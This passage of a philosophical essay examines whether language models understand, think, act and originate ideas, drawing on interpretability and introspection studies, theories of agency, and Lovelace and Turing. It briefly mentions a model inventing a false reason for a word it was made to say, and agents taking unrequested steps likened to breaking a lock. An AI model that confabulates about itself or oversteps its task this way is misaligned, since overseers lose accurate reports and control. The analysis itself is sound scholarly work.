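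They defend the first step by saying that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker, and they put our reliability at well over 99 percent. The hardest case they consider is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced replies from a few simple rules. ELIZA fooled people only briefly. A vice-president who thought he was typing to a person wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

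Our record of judging which things have minds may not apply to language models, because it comes from people, dogs, trees and refrigerators. Nobody trained any of these on a vast amount of human writing, which is full of the signs we use to recognise a mind. Users could tell that ELIZA didn't understand them because its replies soon stopped making sense. A model that only reacted to words, but did so very well, might never fail in this way, so years of using it wouldn't correct the mistaken belief that it understood.

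Cappelen and Dever also object to asking for a theory of understanding before deciding whether something understands. Biologists could identify frogs long before anyone knew what makes an animal a frog, and we find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her. This is a fair account of how an inquiry starts. But people also took whales for fish because of how they look and swim, and had to learn more about whales to discover the mistake.

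### "The departure board told me"

A sceptic can say that "ChatGPT answered my question" is loose talk, like "My refrigerator is angry with me." Cappelen and Dever reply that people stand by the first kind of remark when challenged, but not the second. Someone asked whether her refrigerator can really be angry will admit she only meant that the ice machine is broken. Someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will insist that it did, and add that it gave her several options. Cappelen and Dever also say that loose talk can usually be qualified with words such as "roughly", as in "Dinner will be ready in roughly an hour", but that our talk about language models can't.

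This shows that people mean what they say, but not that what they mean involves a mind. A traveller says that the departure board told her the train leaves at six. If a friend asks whether boards really tell people things, she may well say yes, it lists all the trains. She isn't speaking loosely, and she doesn't think the board has beliefs. "Tell" and "answer" have an ordinary sense that requires only that something supplies information in response to a need for it. In that sense, step 1 is obviously true, but it doesn't support step 4, which requires answering to be something a speaker does. In the more demanding sense, step 4 is fine, but the sceptic denies step 1.

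The second step, from answers to knowledge, is better supported. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who agrees that Claude correctly told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They say that Adam would have no reason to give students exams and would have to treat Claude's long run of correct answers as a fluke. Adam does have to explain the correct answers, but he can do so without calling them a fluke. A printed table of boiling points is also reliable, because somebody who knew the subject compiled it. Exams are good evidence about students because students go wrong in a limited range of ways. Mancoridis and colleagues questioned that assumption for models. So whether Claude knows things depends on how it produces its answers, and an answer alone doesn't show that.

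Most philosophers accept the third step, that knowing something involves believing it. The best-known challenge is a 1966 example from the philosopher Colin Radford. A man in an oral quiz insists that he knows no English history and thinks he is guessing, but he gets several dates right because he learned them at school and has forgotten doing so. Radford thought that the man knew the dates without believing them. Even if the step holds, someone who doubts that models have stable beliefs, because their answers can change with the wording of the prompt, can use it to conclude that models don't know things either.

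People do some things without intending to, such as tapping a foot to music. Explaining why water boils isn't much like that, so if the model's answer is a real speech act, it is reasonable to look for an intention behind it. The argument is again weakest in assuming that the answer is a speech act.

There is a reason to accept these steps for people and not for models, although Cappelen and Dever would call that special pleading. In people, answering, knowing, believing and intending nearly always occur together, so each is good evidence of the others. Developers train models on the replies of people who did all four, so we would expect good answers from a model that had acquired knowledge and beliefs and also, at least for common questions, from one that had only learned what such answers look like. An answer about the jet is better evidence of which kind of model gave it than an answer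 about the mountain.

### Aquariums and citrus fruits

Thinking about a subject is easiest to distinguish from writing about it when the writing is about something else. A woman can copy out an address while thinking about her holiday, and nothing she writes will show it. Researchers have looked for something similar in models by asking them to write one thing while thinking about another.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) had Claude models write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He found a pattern of activations for aquariums by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then measured how closely the model's activations matched this pattern while it wrote the sentence.

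All the models matched the word's pattern more closely when told to think about the word than when told not to. Most showed some of the pattern even when told not to, much as people still think about something they are told not to think about. In Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern had faded by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the sentence. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. The difference was much smaller, or disappeared, when the prompt only included a remark such as "I often think about aquariums" or its negation.

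Lindsey suggests that some of a model's attention probably carries earlier words forward whatever the instructions are, and that an instruction to think about a word may mark it as important, just as an instruction to write about it would. This mundane explanation may well be right. If so, the model has no special faculty for private thought, but it still has an internal state separate from its output.

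He also told models that researchers might insert a thought into their activations, asked whether they noticed one, and on some trials added the activation pattern for a word. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before mentioning the word, and then named the right concept. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an inserted thought in 100 trials without one. Adding the patterns didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it more likely to agree.

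In one of the failures, Lindsey added the pattern for "ocean". The model generated a denial that it had noticed anything, followed by "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected the output without being reported in it.

A success rate of one in five is poor, and Lindsey suggests that even the successes may come from a simple mechanism that detects unusual activity. He used only a few prompts, and another Claude model graded the replies. But the experiment tests whether a model can report its own states, which isn't required for thinking about something. A two-year-old can think about her lost shoe without knowing that she is thinking. The low rate is therefore stronger evidence against trusting what models say about themselves than against their having anything in mind.

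### Words the model could say

Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal states of a particular kind, those that a model is in a position to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would change the model's final state, at that position and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

J = average of (change in final state ÷ change in this layer's state)

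Both states are long lists of numbers, so J is a large grid of numbers. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the weights that normally turn the final state into words, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would tend to make the model produce at some point, in some context. The averaging separates what the model's output could be about from the text it will produce next.

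In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." In the middle of "crookedly", the top word read from several layers was "orange", and "lemon" sometimes appeared near it. In the last few layers, the rest of "crookedly" appeared instead. When the model was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared in later layers.

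In the control conditions, the target almost never appeared without any instruction. But mentioning a concept could bring it up nearly as strongly as an instruction to think about it, so "orange" may have appeared largely because the prompt mentioned "citrus fruits". The sum is harder to explain that way, because neither nine nor seven was in the prompt.

Other experiments tested whether the model uses such states. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, the swap produced the intended answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap could have worked because the pattern for "ant" already contained a bit of "6", so the researchers also tried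 swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals had to be done earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

The experiment most relevant to the difference between tracking something and having it in mind used passages in Spanish. The model had to continue the passage, name its language, or name a famous author who wrote in that language. When researchers swapped the model's state for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model was tracking the language in both cases, but only some of its tasks depended on the state it could put into words. Results were similar across eight passages.

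In a similar test, the model had to break lines of text at the right width, which requires some record of their length. While it did this, no numbers appeared among the words it was in a position to say. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the model's answer.

They then removed the ten most active of these states at each position, except any that matched words the model was about to write. The model could still classify text and find answers in a passage. On two-step questions like the one about the spider, the strongest version of this intervention reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

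### What a list of words leaves out

These states fit much of the description of having something in mind. They stand for something, they can persist while the model writes about something else, and the model can use them for more than one task. One theory of consciousness holds that the brain has a "global workspace", a small store of information that many separate processes can use. Gurnee and colleagues compare the model's states to the contents of such a workspace, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

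Their method is seriously limited for the question about water because it produces a list of words without showing how they are related. If "pressure", "lower" and "boiling" all appeared while the model answered, it might be representing that low pressure lowers the boiling point, or that boiling lowers the pressure. Thinking about water in the ordinary sense includes thinking *that* something is true of it. The spider experiment gives some indirect evidence of structure, because the model did the right thing with the animal it had identified. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the model may organise these states in ways their method can't detect. The method also misses many concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and it produces some lists that no one can interpret.

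All of this is also Anthropic's research on its own models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache say they had several rounds of discussion with Lindsey in May and June, while the report was still changing, partly in response to their queries. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication.

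The results suggest that answering one question about a subject may count as thinking about it, while answering another may not. Recalling a single fact was among the tasks that tended not to need the states the model could put into words. The familiar question about the mountain may be like that, and a model might answer it much as it continues a passage in Spanish. The question about the jet requires the model to get from the altitude to the cabin, then to the pressure, and then to a temperature. Neither study tried this, but if "pressure" appeared along the way and swapping it for something else spoiled the answer, that would be good evidence that the model was thinking about the pressure in the cabin.

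### Questions in an examination

Responding to a prompt doesn't rule out thinking about its subject, though some people would still use it to argue that the model isn't thinking about water. An examination candidate who reads "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain?" is also responding to a prompt, and she can think about water even though she may have been thinking about something else until she read the question.

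What prompts a thought does not by itself determine what the thought is about. When the smell of pasta makes a hiker think of her grandmother, the thought is about her grandmother, not the pasta. The same exam question may lead one candidate to think about air pressure and another about the cold. A photograph of a kettle on a summit might have led the first candidate to the same thought about pressure.

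In another experiment, Lindsey set a model's reply to the word "bread" when nothing in the conversation called for it, then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Normally it called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to its activations before the reply, it was more likely to claim that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. If the resulting state was about anything, it was about bread rather than Lindsey, who caused it.

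A prompt can also supply content, in which case the model deserves less credit for the answer. The exam question "Given that air pressure falls with height, why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain?" contains most of the explanation, so a candidate who got full marks might only have rearranged the question. The prompt about webs and legs didn't contain the word "spider", so the model had to get it from what it had learned in training, as a candidate gets an explanation from what she learned at school when the question doesn't supply it.

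Unlike the model, the candidate has thoughts before and after the exam. That difference bears on agency, because it affects whether a model can start anything by itself, but it matters little to whether answering a prompt counts as thinking about its subject. A patient might sleep without dreaming except when a nurse wakes him to ask a question. If she asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and he works it out before falling asleep again, he has thought about water.

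## Agency: whether a model that waits for a prompt can act

Agency is the capacity to do things, as opposed to having things happen to you. When a nurse wakes a patient to ask him about boiling water, waking up happens to him, but working out the answer is something he does. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares a person who reaches for a bicycle with one whom the wind pushes towards it. Both may end up touching the bicycle, but only the first has acted. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and whether a model acts when it answers a question depends partly on who is right.

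### Three accounts of action

In 1963 Donald Davidson proposed that a person acts when a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, causes what she does. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch controls the lamp. If the light also alerts a burglar outside, she has alerted him unintentionally. For Davidson, flipping the switch and alerting the burglar are one action under two descriptions, and it counts as her action only if she intended it under at least one of them.

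The belief and desire also have to cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do that, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally.

On this account, a model's answer is an action if it is caused by something that works as a desire together with something that works as a belief, and not accidentally, as in the climber's case. There is good evidence that models represent some facts. It is less clear that they have stable beliefs, and harder still to identify anything in them that works as a desire.

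Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set a different standard in 2009, which a bacterium can meet without believing anything:

1. Individuality. The system keeps itself in existence and separate from its surroundings. A bacterium's metabolism makes its parts and the membrane around them.
2. Being the source of its activity. The system regulates its own dealings with its surroundings. The bacterium swims towards sugar instead of drifting there.
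3. Norms of its own. Some things are good or bad for the system because of what it is. Sugar keeps the bacterium going and poison breaks it down.

When a nurse feeds a patient, the patient benefits, but the feeding isn't his action because he isn't its source.

Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to ChatGPT. They hold that it lacks individuality, because people maintain it and nothing it writes keeps it in existence. They also hold that it lacks norms of its own, because the error signal that shapes it comes from outside and bad answers don't put it at risk of breaking down. But they think it is partly the source of its activity. They compare producing a reply to rolling downhill from the prompt, with each token the model writes changing the slope ahead. Memory, tools and written plans let it change the slope much more.

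They conclude that ChatGPT is not an autonomous agent but an automaton, a "library-that-talks". This conclusion depends partly on their definitions. They reserve "action" for agents, use "operation" for what machines do, and use "task" for anything that either can carry out. Someone who defines "action" more broadly could accept most of their description of how ChatGPT works and still say that it acts.

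Self-maintenance is also hard to defend as a requirement for action in general. A woman on a ventilator can't keep herself alive unaided, but she acts when she dictates her will. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that her cells still maintain themselves, and that her habits and projects form a mental identity that her actions help preserve. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why dictating a will would stop being an action if it preserved nothing.

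Patrick Butlin drops that requirement. In his view, agency depends on whether a system is sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs, that is, whether it produces them for what they lead to. A dog meets this condition if it scratches at the door because scratching gets the door opened. Butlin developed the idea for systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards its outputs bring.

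A base model doesn't seem to be a good candidate for agency, since its training scores each token by how well it predicts the text, regardless of what the token would lead to. Post-training can reward a model for the results of its outputs. Suppose developers reward a coding agent only if its program passes the tests at the end. Running the program to get an error message isn't rewarded in itself, but training will favour it because it helps the agent find the fault. To check whether the trained agent runs the program because the messages help, researchers could make the messages useless. If that is why the agent runs it, the agent should soon stop, much as a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food.

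### More than one dimension

Leonard Dung argues that agency has several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, planning and acting for reasons, so a system can have a lot of one and little of another. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, similarly list seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, expecting results, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. They count a sponge larva as an agent with a low agency profile, because it swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room.

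A driverless taxi chooses its route and can brake without consulting anyone, but the passenger chooses the destination. Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the end goals of today's AI agents, which can choose only sub-goals and plans, whereas people and other animals also form and revise their end goals.

This describes AI agents better than a plain yes or no. It is less useful for questions that need a yes or no answer, such as whether a chatbot that wrote "The museum is open on Mondays" has told anybody anything.

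### The argument from prompting

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers and found that they thought models were "servile, passive, and incurious". One complained that a model answers questions but never says that it is puzzled or asks what you think, so that any conversation with it is like an interview. The models of the time had been trained to be helpful, which may explain much of this. But many people see a deeper reason in the fact that a model does nothing until somebody prompts it:

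1. An agent starts at least some of its own activity.
2. A language model starts none of its activity.
3. So a language model is not an agent.

A model spends a lot of time doing nothing. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that a computer can stop after any token, wait for any length of time and then continue without affecting the text. A cook's brain can't be paused like that, and if it could, the food would keep cooking in the meantime. Nothing happens in the model during these pauses, but that doesn't settle whether it acts while it is generating text.

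A butler who does only what his employer orders still acts. Told to close the windows because it looks like rain, he starts on the top floor and moves a vase out of the way. Someone who thinks an agent must start some of its own activity can reply that the butler does, since he could have refused the order and does as he pleases on Sundays.

A patient who slept for the rest of his life except when a nurse woke him with a question would never again begin anything unprompted, but he would still be doing something each time he worked out an answer. People with auto-activation deficit, a rare condition caused by damage deep in the brain, come close to this. They may sit for hours doing nothing, but can answer questions and solve problems fairly well when somebody prompts them. They have lost much of their initiative, but it would be wrong, and cruel, to conclude that they can't act.

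So the first premise is false if "starts" means beginning without an outside cue. The premise is more plausible if "starts" means that what an agent does has to come from the agent. The nurse's question sets the patient thinking, but his knowledge and reasoning produce the answer. On this second reading, the second premise needs separate support, because a prompt doesn't contain everything that goes into a model's answer either.

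The premise looks weakest for a system that works for days after one instruction, such as the agent collecting boiling points in the Alps. Suppose a website goes down on the third day, so the agent takes a resort's altitude from a map and writes a short program to calculate the boiling point there. The instruction mentioned neither the map nor the program. Each pass through the network still has text as its input, but by now most of that text is the agent's earlier output and search results. Tracing all of this back to the first instruction doesn't show that the agent can't act, because everything a butler does at work can be traced back to his taking the job, and he still acts.

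Software restarts the model after each step. If that were what kept the model from being an agent, a timer that sent it a blank prompt every morning would bring it closer to being one, which seems absurd. The argument from prompting is based on what starts a system, but how the system gets from there to what it does matters more for agency.

### Speaking as a kind of acting

J. L. Austin, and later Searle, argued that speaking is a way of acting. People use sentences to promise, warn, order and inform, and these speech acts need intentions. Critics of machine agency can therefore argue that models don't perform speech acts, because a speaker must be able to act, whatever acts has intentions, and models have none. Cappelen and Dever reason in the opposite direction, from the premise that ChatGPT answers questions to the conclusion that it has intentions. Both sides accept that speech acts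 need intentions, so the critics' argument depends on whether models have any.

One reason to think language models don't act comes from Kant's distinction between mechanisms and organisms. A watch serves its maker's purposes, while an organism maintains and repairs itself, so at least one of its purposes is its own. On this view a model is like the watch, so it can go wrong but not on purpose. A teacher can misremember a date, but can also write a false one on the board to see whether students notice.

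A model can produce a false sentence without malfunctioning. If a user asks for a quiz with one false statement, the model may write that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain. Researchers could check whether its internal states represent that water boils at a lower temperature there. If they do, the false sentence is what we should expect from a model that is working properly. The user supplied the goal, as a Kantian will point out, but a person can act intentionally on a goal someone else supplied, as a butler does when he closes the windows for his employer.

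The butler accepted the order for reasons of his own, such as his wages. So the Kantian must also claim that borrowed goals have to rest on a goal that belongs to the agent, which is close to the 2009 condition about norms. This is a reasonable view of what makes a life one's own, but it seems too strong as a condition on every action, since we don't need to know why the butler took the job to tell that he closed the windows intentionally.

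Even if a model does perform speech acts, it may lack the normative standing that would let others hold it to what it asserts.

### Whether sampling is choosing

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* directs a related argument at moral responsibility:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself.
2. Such an agent must have states that mean something to it, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
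3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither such states nor that ability, so they aren't morally responsible for anything.

The first step relies on a contrast between a man who deliberately deceives someone and a man who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame the deceiver because his act expresses a commitment, even if a bad one.

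The title refers to the random draw that picks each token, which may look like choosing among alternatives. The paper argues that randomness doesn't make an outcome anyone's own doing. This is surely right, since a man whose arm twitched at random wouldn't be any freer for it.

But the random draw is only the last step in producing a word. Suppose a model gives "lower" a probability of 98 percent and "higher" 1 percent as the next word in its answer about the mountain. The computation that produced those probabilities, rather than chance, explains nearly all of why the model writes "lower". Developers can also remove chance by having the software always take the most probable token. So the case against choice has to rest on the claim that the earlier computation doesn't weigh reasons.

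Functionalists would say that a state with the causal role of a commitment is a commitment. The paper answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. This is a good answer to someone who looks only at behavior, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. They would ask, for example, whether a model that has agreed to use Celsius has an internal state that keeps it using Celsius and makes it correct a stray Fahrenheit figure. If it does, the critic has to explain what else a commitment involves.

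Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier events determined it, as long as the process that produced it responds to reasons. The paper accepts this standard and says that models don't meet it because statistical correlations govern what they write. But that claim mainly describes what a model learned from. To find out whether a model responds to reasons, we have to change the reasons and see whether its output changes. Experiments that did this by editing chains of thought got different results on different tasks.

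The paper also describes a model that defends keeping promises in one conversation and justifies breaking them in another. This is decent evidence that the model has no lasting position on promises. Debating-club students also argue both sides, but they usually know which one they believe.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that models can't act. A three-year-old who hides her brother's shoe has acted, and so has a dog that digs up the roses, although we don't hold either responsible as we would an adult.

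### Agents with no task

One way to examine the argument from prompting is to give an agent no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from four companies three times each, for ten cycles per run. After each reply, software restarted the model with its earlier messages. The model could store notes or write to a human operator, who wrote only in reply. The opening text included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want".

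The model wasn't idle in any of the 18 runs, and in seven it set itself a project. In one of those seven, OpenAI's o3 chose ant colonies as its subject, proposed a "negative pheromone" that would mark routes to avoid, and wrote code to simulate it. It couldn't run the code but found four bugs by going through it step by step.

In four other runs, the model experimented on itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start the next cycle by sending the operator a message, but it started by rereading its notes about itself. In the remaining seven runs, the model wrote philosophy, much of it about its own nature.

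The subject of a run depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 turned into projects, all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy, and xAI's Grok 4 produced one run of each kind. Szeider had set the randomness low, so it isn't very surprising that runs of the same model were similar. But Grok 4 had the lowest setting, and its runs still varied.

The text that gave the model "no task" also described it as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. A model that followed these instructions would therefore have explored something. Software also started every cycle. Ten cycles are too few to show whether a model would keep finding new subjects or lose variety, as some long conversations between models do.

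The experiment shows that a model can settle on a goal nobody gave it, since the opening text didn't mention ants, though it doesn't show that a model can start itself. An employee whose boss tells her to take the afternoon off and enjoy herself is also following an instruction, but if she goes to look at ants, that was her idea. Szeider thinks the patterns most likely come from training data. That could explain why GPT-5 turns to projects and Opus 4.1 to philosophy, but people's interests also have a history, and we don't usually say that someone else chose how they spend an afternoon off because of it.

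Szeider also reports that no model asked for more abilities or complained about its limits. This is weak evidence that models lack such goals, because the opening text invited them to explore and enjoy themselves, and they had little to complain about.

### Paris or New York

Davidson's account requires that an agent's beliefs help cause its actions. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues looked for this causal role in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave a model a question and a false answer, such as "According to the BBC, the capital of France is New York", and let it reason before answering.

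While the model reasoned, they copied its internal states into separate runs of the same model, in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted that state towards Paris. Each question got a score, which was roughly the share of states that counted towards the true answer minus the share that counted towards the false one. A positive score means that the true answer was stronger. These are the median scores on factual questions:

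| What the prompt added | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, with an order to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Asserting the false answer had a much larger effect than mentioning it, and a reliable source had a larger effect than an unreliable one. Evidence should affect a belief in this way, but Gemma gave far too much weight to claims it had the information to reject.

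The researchers then strengthened the state for whichever answer the model hadn't chosen. This worked in between 66.7 and 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task, where chance would give about 50. However, they counted a case as a success if the strengthened answer's score rose relative to the other's. A drop from 99 to 97 percent confidence in Paris would count, so these figures don't measure how often a model changed its answer.

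The last row of the table raises a more serious doubt. An order to trust the user gives the model a reason to write "New York", but no reason to believe that New York is the capital of France. Similarly, a clerk whose manager insists on a wrong date may write it on the form while still believing the right one. If such an order lowers the score, the score may partly measure the answer the model is preparing to give, which would help explain why strengthening the state affects the answer.

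Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also assume that models are agents and treat the final answer as the action. Their results support part of Davidson's picture, namely that internal states that respond to evidence help produce what a model writes. They didn't look for a desire, such as a wish to be right or to please the user, that would turn a state about Paris into a reason for writing "Paris".

### Steps nobody asked for

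In 2026, agents built on language models took steps that nobody had asked for. These steps do not prove that the agents now act on their own account. An unrequested step can be a malfunction, or it can be a means of carrying out an order, as when a butler who is told to fetch wine breaks the lock on the cellar.

To tell whether such a step is more like the leak or the broken lock, we would need to know whether it served the agent's task and whether the agent would have dropped it if an easier way had been available. A step that passes both tests is good evidence of agency on Butlin's account. It is also what Chai and Railton mean by a sub-goal, so it doesn't show that the agent had an end goal of its own. Better evidence of an end goal would be an agent that kept returning to the same unrequested aim during different tasks, even when this made it worse at them.

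### Who would be acting

If an AI agent sends a hotel in Zermatt an email that nobody asked for, it isn't obvious who or what sent it. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. A prompt sets up a character, and the model continues the text as that character would. The model can play an endless variety of characters, and on this account it has no goals of its own.

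Role play doesn't make the consequences of an action less real. If a model with an email account writes to a hotel while playing a character, the hotel still receives the message. The model is like an actor who plays a waiter and serves real soup, rather than one who pretends to kill someone on stage.

One important flaw in the comparison with actors is that an actor has intentions of his own, such as giving a good performance, and can walk off the stage. If nothing behind the character has goals, either the character acts or nobody does. Keeling and Street's view that such a character can be real is easier to accept for an assistant whose habits post-training has made fairly stable than for a medieval monk the model plays for only two replies.

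In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner calls models trained only to predict text, such as GPT-3, "agent smoothies" because they blend the writing of millions of people with different aims. If a user insults one, it may write an angry reply, but if the insult is deleted from the prompt, no grudge remains. Buckner allows that the description may not fit later models. He thinks a model could be one part of an agent, doing the job that inner speech does for people, while other parts supply memory, imagination and lasting goals.

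The agent in the Alps already has a simple version of this structure. Its goal is in the instruction and its notes, its general knowledge is in the weights, and the software keeps it running. If someone replaced the model on the second day, the new one could read the notes and carry on to the next resort, whereas the original model could not continue the search for boiling points without the instruction and notes. This suggests that the whole system acts over those days, not the model alone. Beckmann and Butlin may still be right that replacing the model would put a second mind in place of the first, if there are any minds there.

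## What it takes to originate an idea

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She was warning against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers, as the full note in *Ada Lovelace* (2012) shows. Showing that a machine can act wouldn't answer her, because a clerk who copies out a letter acts without originating any of the ideas in it.

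Lovelace thought the Engine could produce results nobody had yet. In another of her notes, which the website Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, she says it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided we knew the series of operations. She thought some of these results might be very valuable and impossible to reach by hand. But in the sentence after the famous one, which the University of Oslo Library quotes, she says the Engine "can follow analysis" but has no power of "anticipating any analytical relations or truths". For example, it could have printed the boiling point of water at every village in the Alps, but only if somebody had already found the formula.

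### Surprise and learning

Turing (1950) restated the objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines often surprised him, mainly because he was careless in working out what they would do. He also thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but a person can know the rules without knowing the answer.

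Turing's second reply was that machines can learn. He proposed building something like a child's mind and teaching it, partly by reward and punishment. He compared the child's mind to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. A machine taught this way might arrive at some of its own rules for reasoning. He also asked who could be certain that his original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

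Turing admitted that a machine might respond to an idea from outside as a piano string responds to a hammer, sounding briefly and then going quiet. But he thought most human minds were like this too, producing on average less than one idea in response to each idea they receive. If each idea leads to half an idea on average, one idea from outside produces only one more in total (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on). If each leads to more than one, the series can keep growing, like a chain reaction in uranium. Turing asked whether a machine could do this. Since a chain reaction also needs a neutron from outside to start it, this is a better question than whether somebody had to prompt the machine.

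Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects to the first reply because surprise depends on the observer, while Lovelace was writing about the source. An artist can break accepted norms without surprising anyone, and someone who follows instructions exactly can surprise a whole audience. Delacroix calls Turing's surprises trivial, the kind we have whenever we fail to anticipate something. Other surprises make us question how we understand the world, but even these don't require an attempt to originate anything, since a rainbow can cause them.

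Delacroix is right about surprise. She also says that an artist has originated something only if the work has a future, for instance by starting a new practice, and this is harder to accept. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but biologists largely ignored them until 1900, sixteen years after his death. It would be odd to say that he became their originator only then. Delacroix's other requirement, creative autonomy, is more plausible. It takes the ability to question and change the rules, which a pupil doesn't need in order to do long division alone. She thinks that learning machines lack this ability.

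### New to whom, and new in what way

Margaret Boden, a philosopher who studied creativity and computers, distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A girl who works out for herself why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain has an idea that is new to her. Mendel's laws were new both to him and to history.

In *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) apply this to models. A text that isn't in a model's training set is new to the model, and may well never have been written before, because developers train models on nearly all the text they can get. But a new text needn't contain a new idea. Perhaps nobody has ever written "My aunt's kettle boils at a lower temperature in Zermatt than in Nice", but the idea that water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitude is old.

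Boden also distinguished three ways of reaching something new:

- Combination puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as the first person to put wheels on a suitcase did.
- Exploration finds something new within an existing set of rules or a style, as when a chess player discovers a strong move in a well-known opening.
- Transformation changes the rules themselves. Euclid's geometry allows exactly one parallel to a line through a point beside it. In the 1820s János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky each worked out a geometry that allows more than one.

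Someone who only reshuffles other people's ideas hasn't originated any. But a combination of existing things can be an original idea if it solves a problem that they hadn't solved separately, as the wheeled suitcase did.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that agents can combine and explore but deny that they can transform. In their view, transformation needs "hyperpolation", which goes beyond the dimensions of the examples. Suppose a table gives the boiling point of water at 1,000 and 3,000 metres. Interpolation gives a value for 2,000 metres, and extrapolation gives one for 5,000. Hyperpolation might mean asking how dissolved salt changes the boiling point when every entry is for pure water.

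The distinction is useful, but whether something counts as a transformation depends on how we describe the space. Lobachevsky transformed Euclid's geometry by changing one axiom, but he was also exploring the space of possible axiom sets for a geometry. Mathematicians have changed axioms many times since, and a model that learned to do this from their writing could apply it to a new set of axioms. The result would be exploration or transformation depending on which space we had in mind. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that testing for transformation is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem.

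### A hundred random letters

Text can be new and hard to predict without expressing an idea. There are about 10^143 ways to fill a hundred places with letters and spaces, so a program that picks them at random will almost certainly print something nobody has written before. But the result has no meaning, so nobody could believe it, reject it or build on it, and any other random string could replace it without loss.

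Definitions of creativity therefore usually require an idea to be useful, correct or good in some other way, as well as new. That seems right for creativity but too strict for origination, since people can originate false ideas. In the eighteenth century, many chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, an idea that somebody originated even though the substance doesn't exist.

Producing something valuable isn't enough to originate an idea either. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, Goedecke imagines connecting a random number generator to a program that checks whether a number is prime. About one in seventy thirty-digit numbers is prime, so the pair would soon find one, probably one that nobody had ever written down. Large primes are useful in encryption, but Goedecke says it wouldn't be fair to call the generator smart enough to invent primes. The generator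 can't favour promising numbers, and the checking program does all the sorting afterwards.

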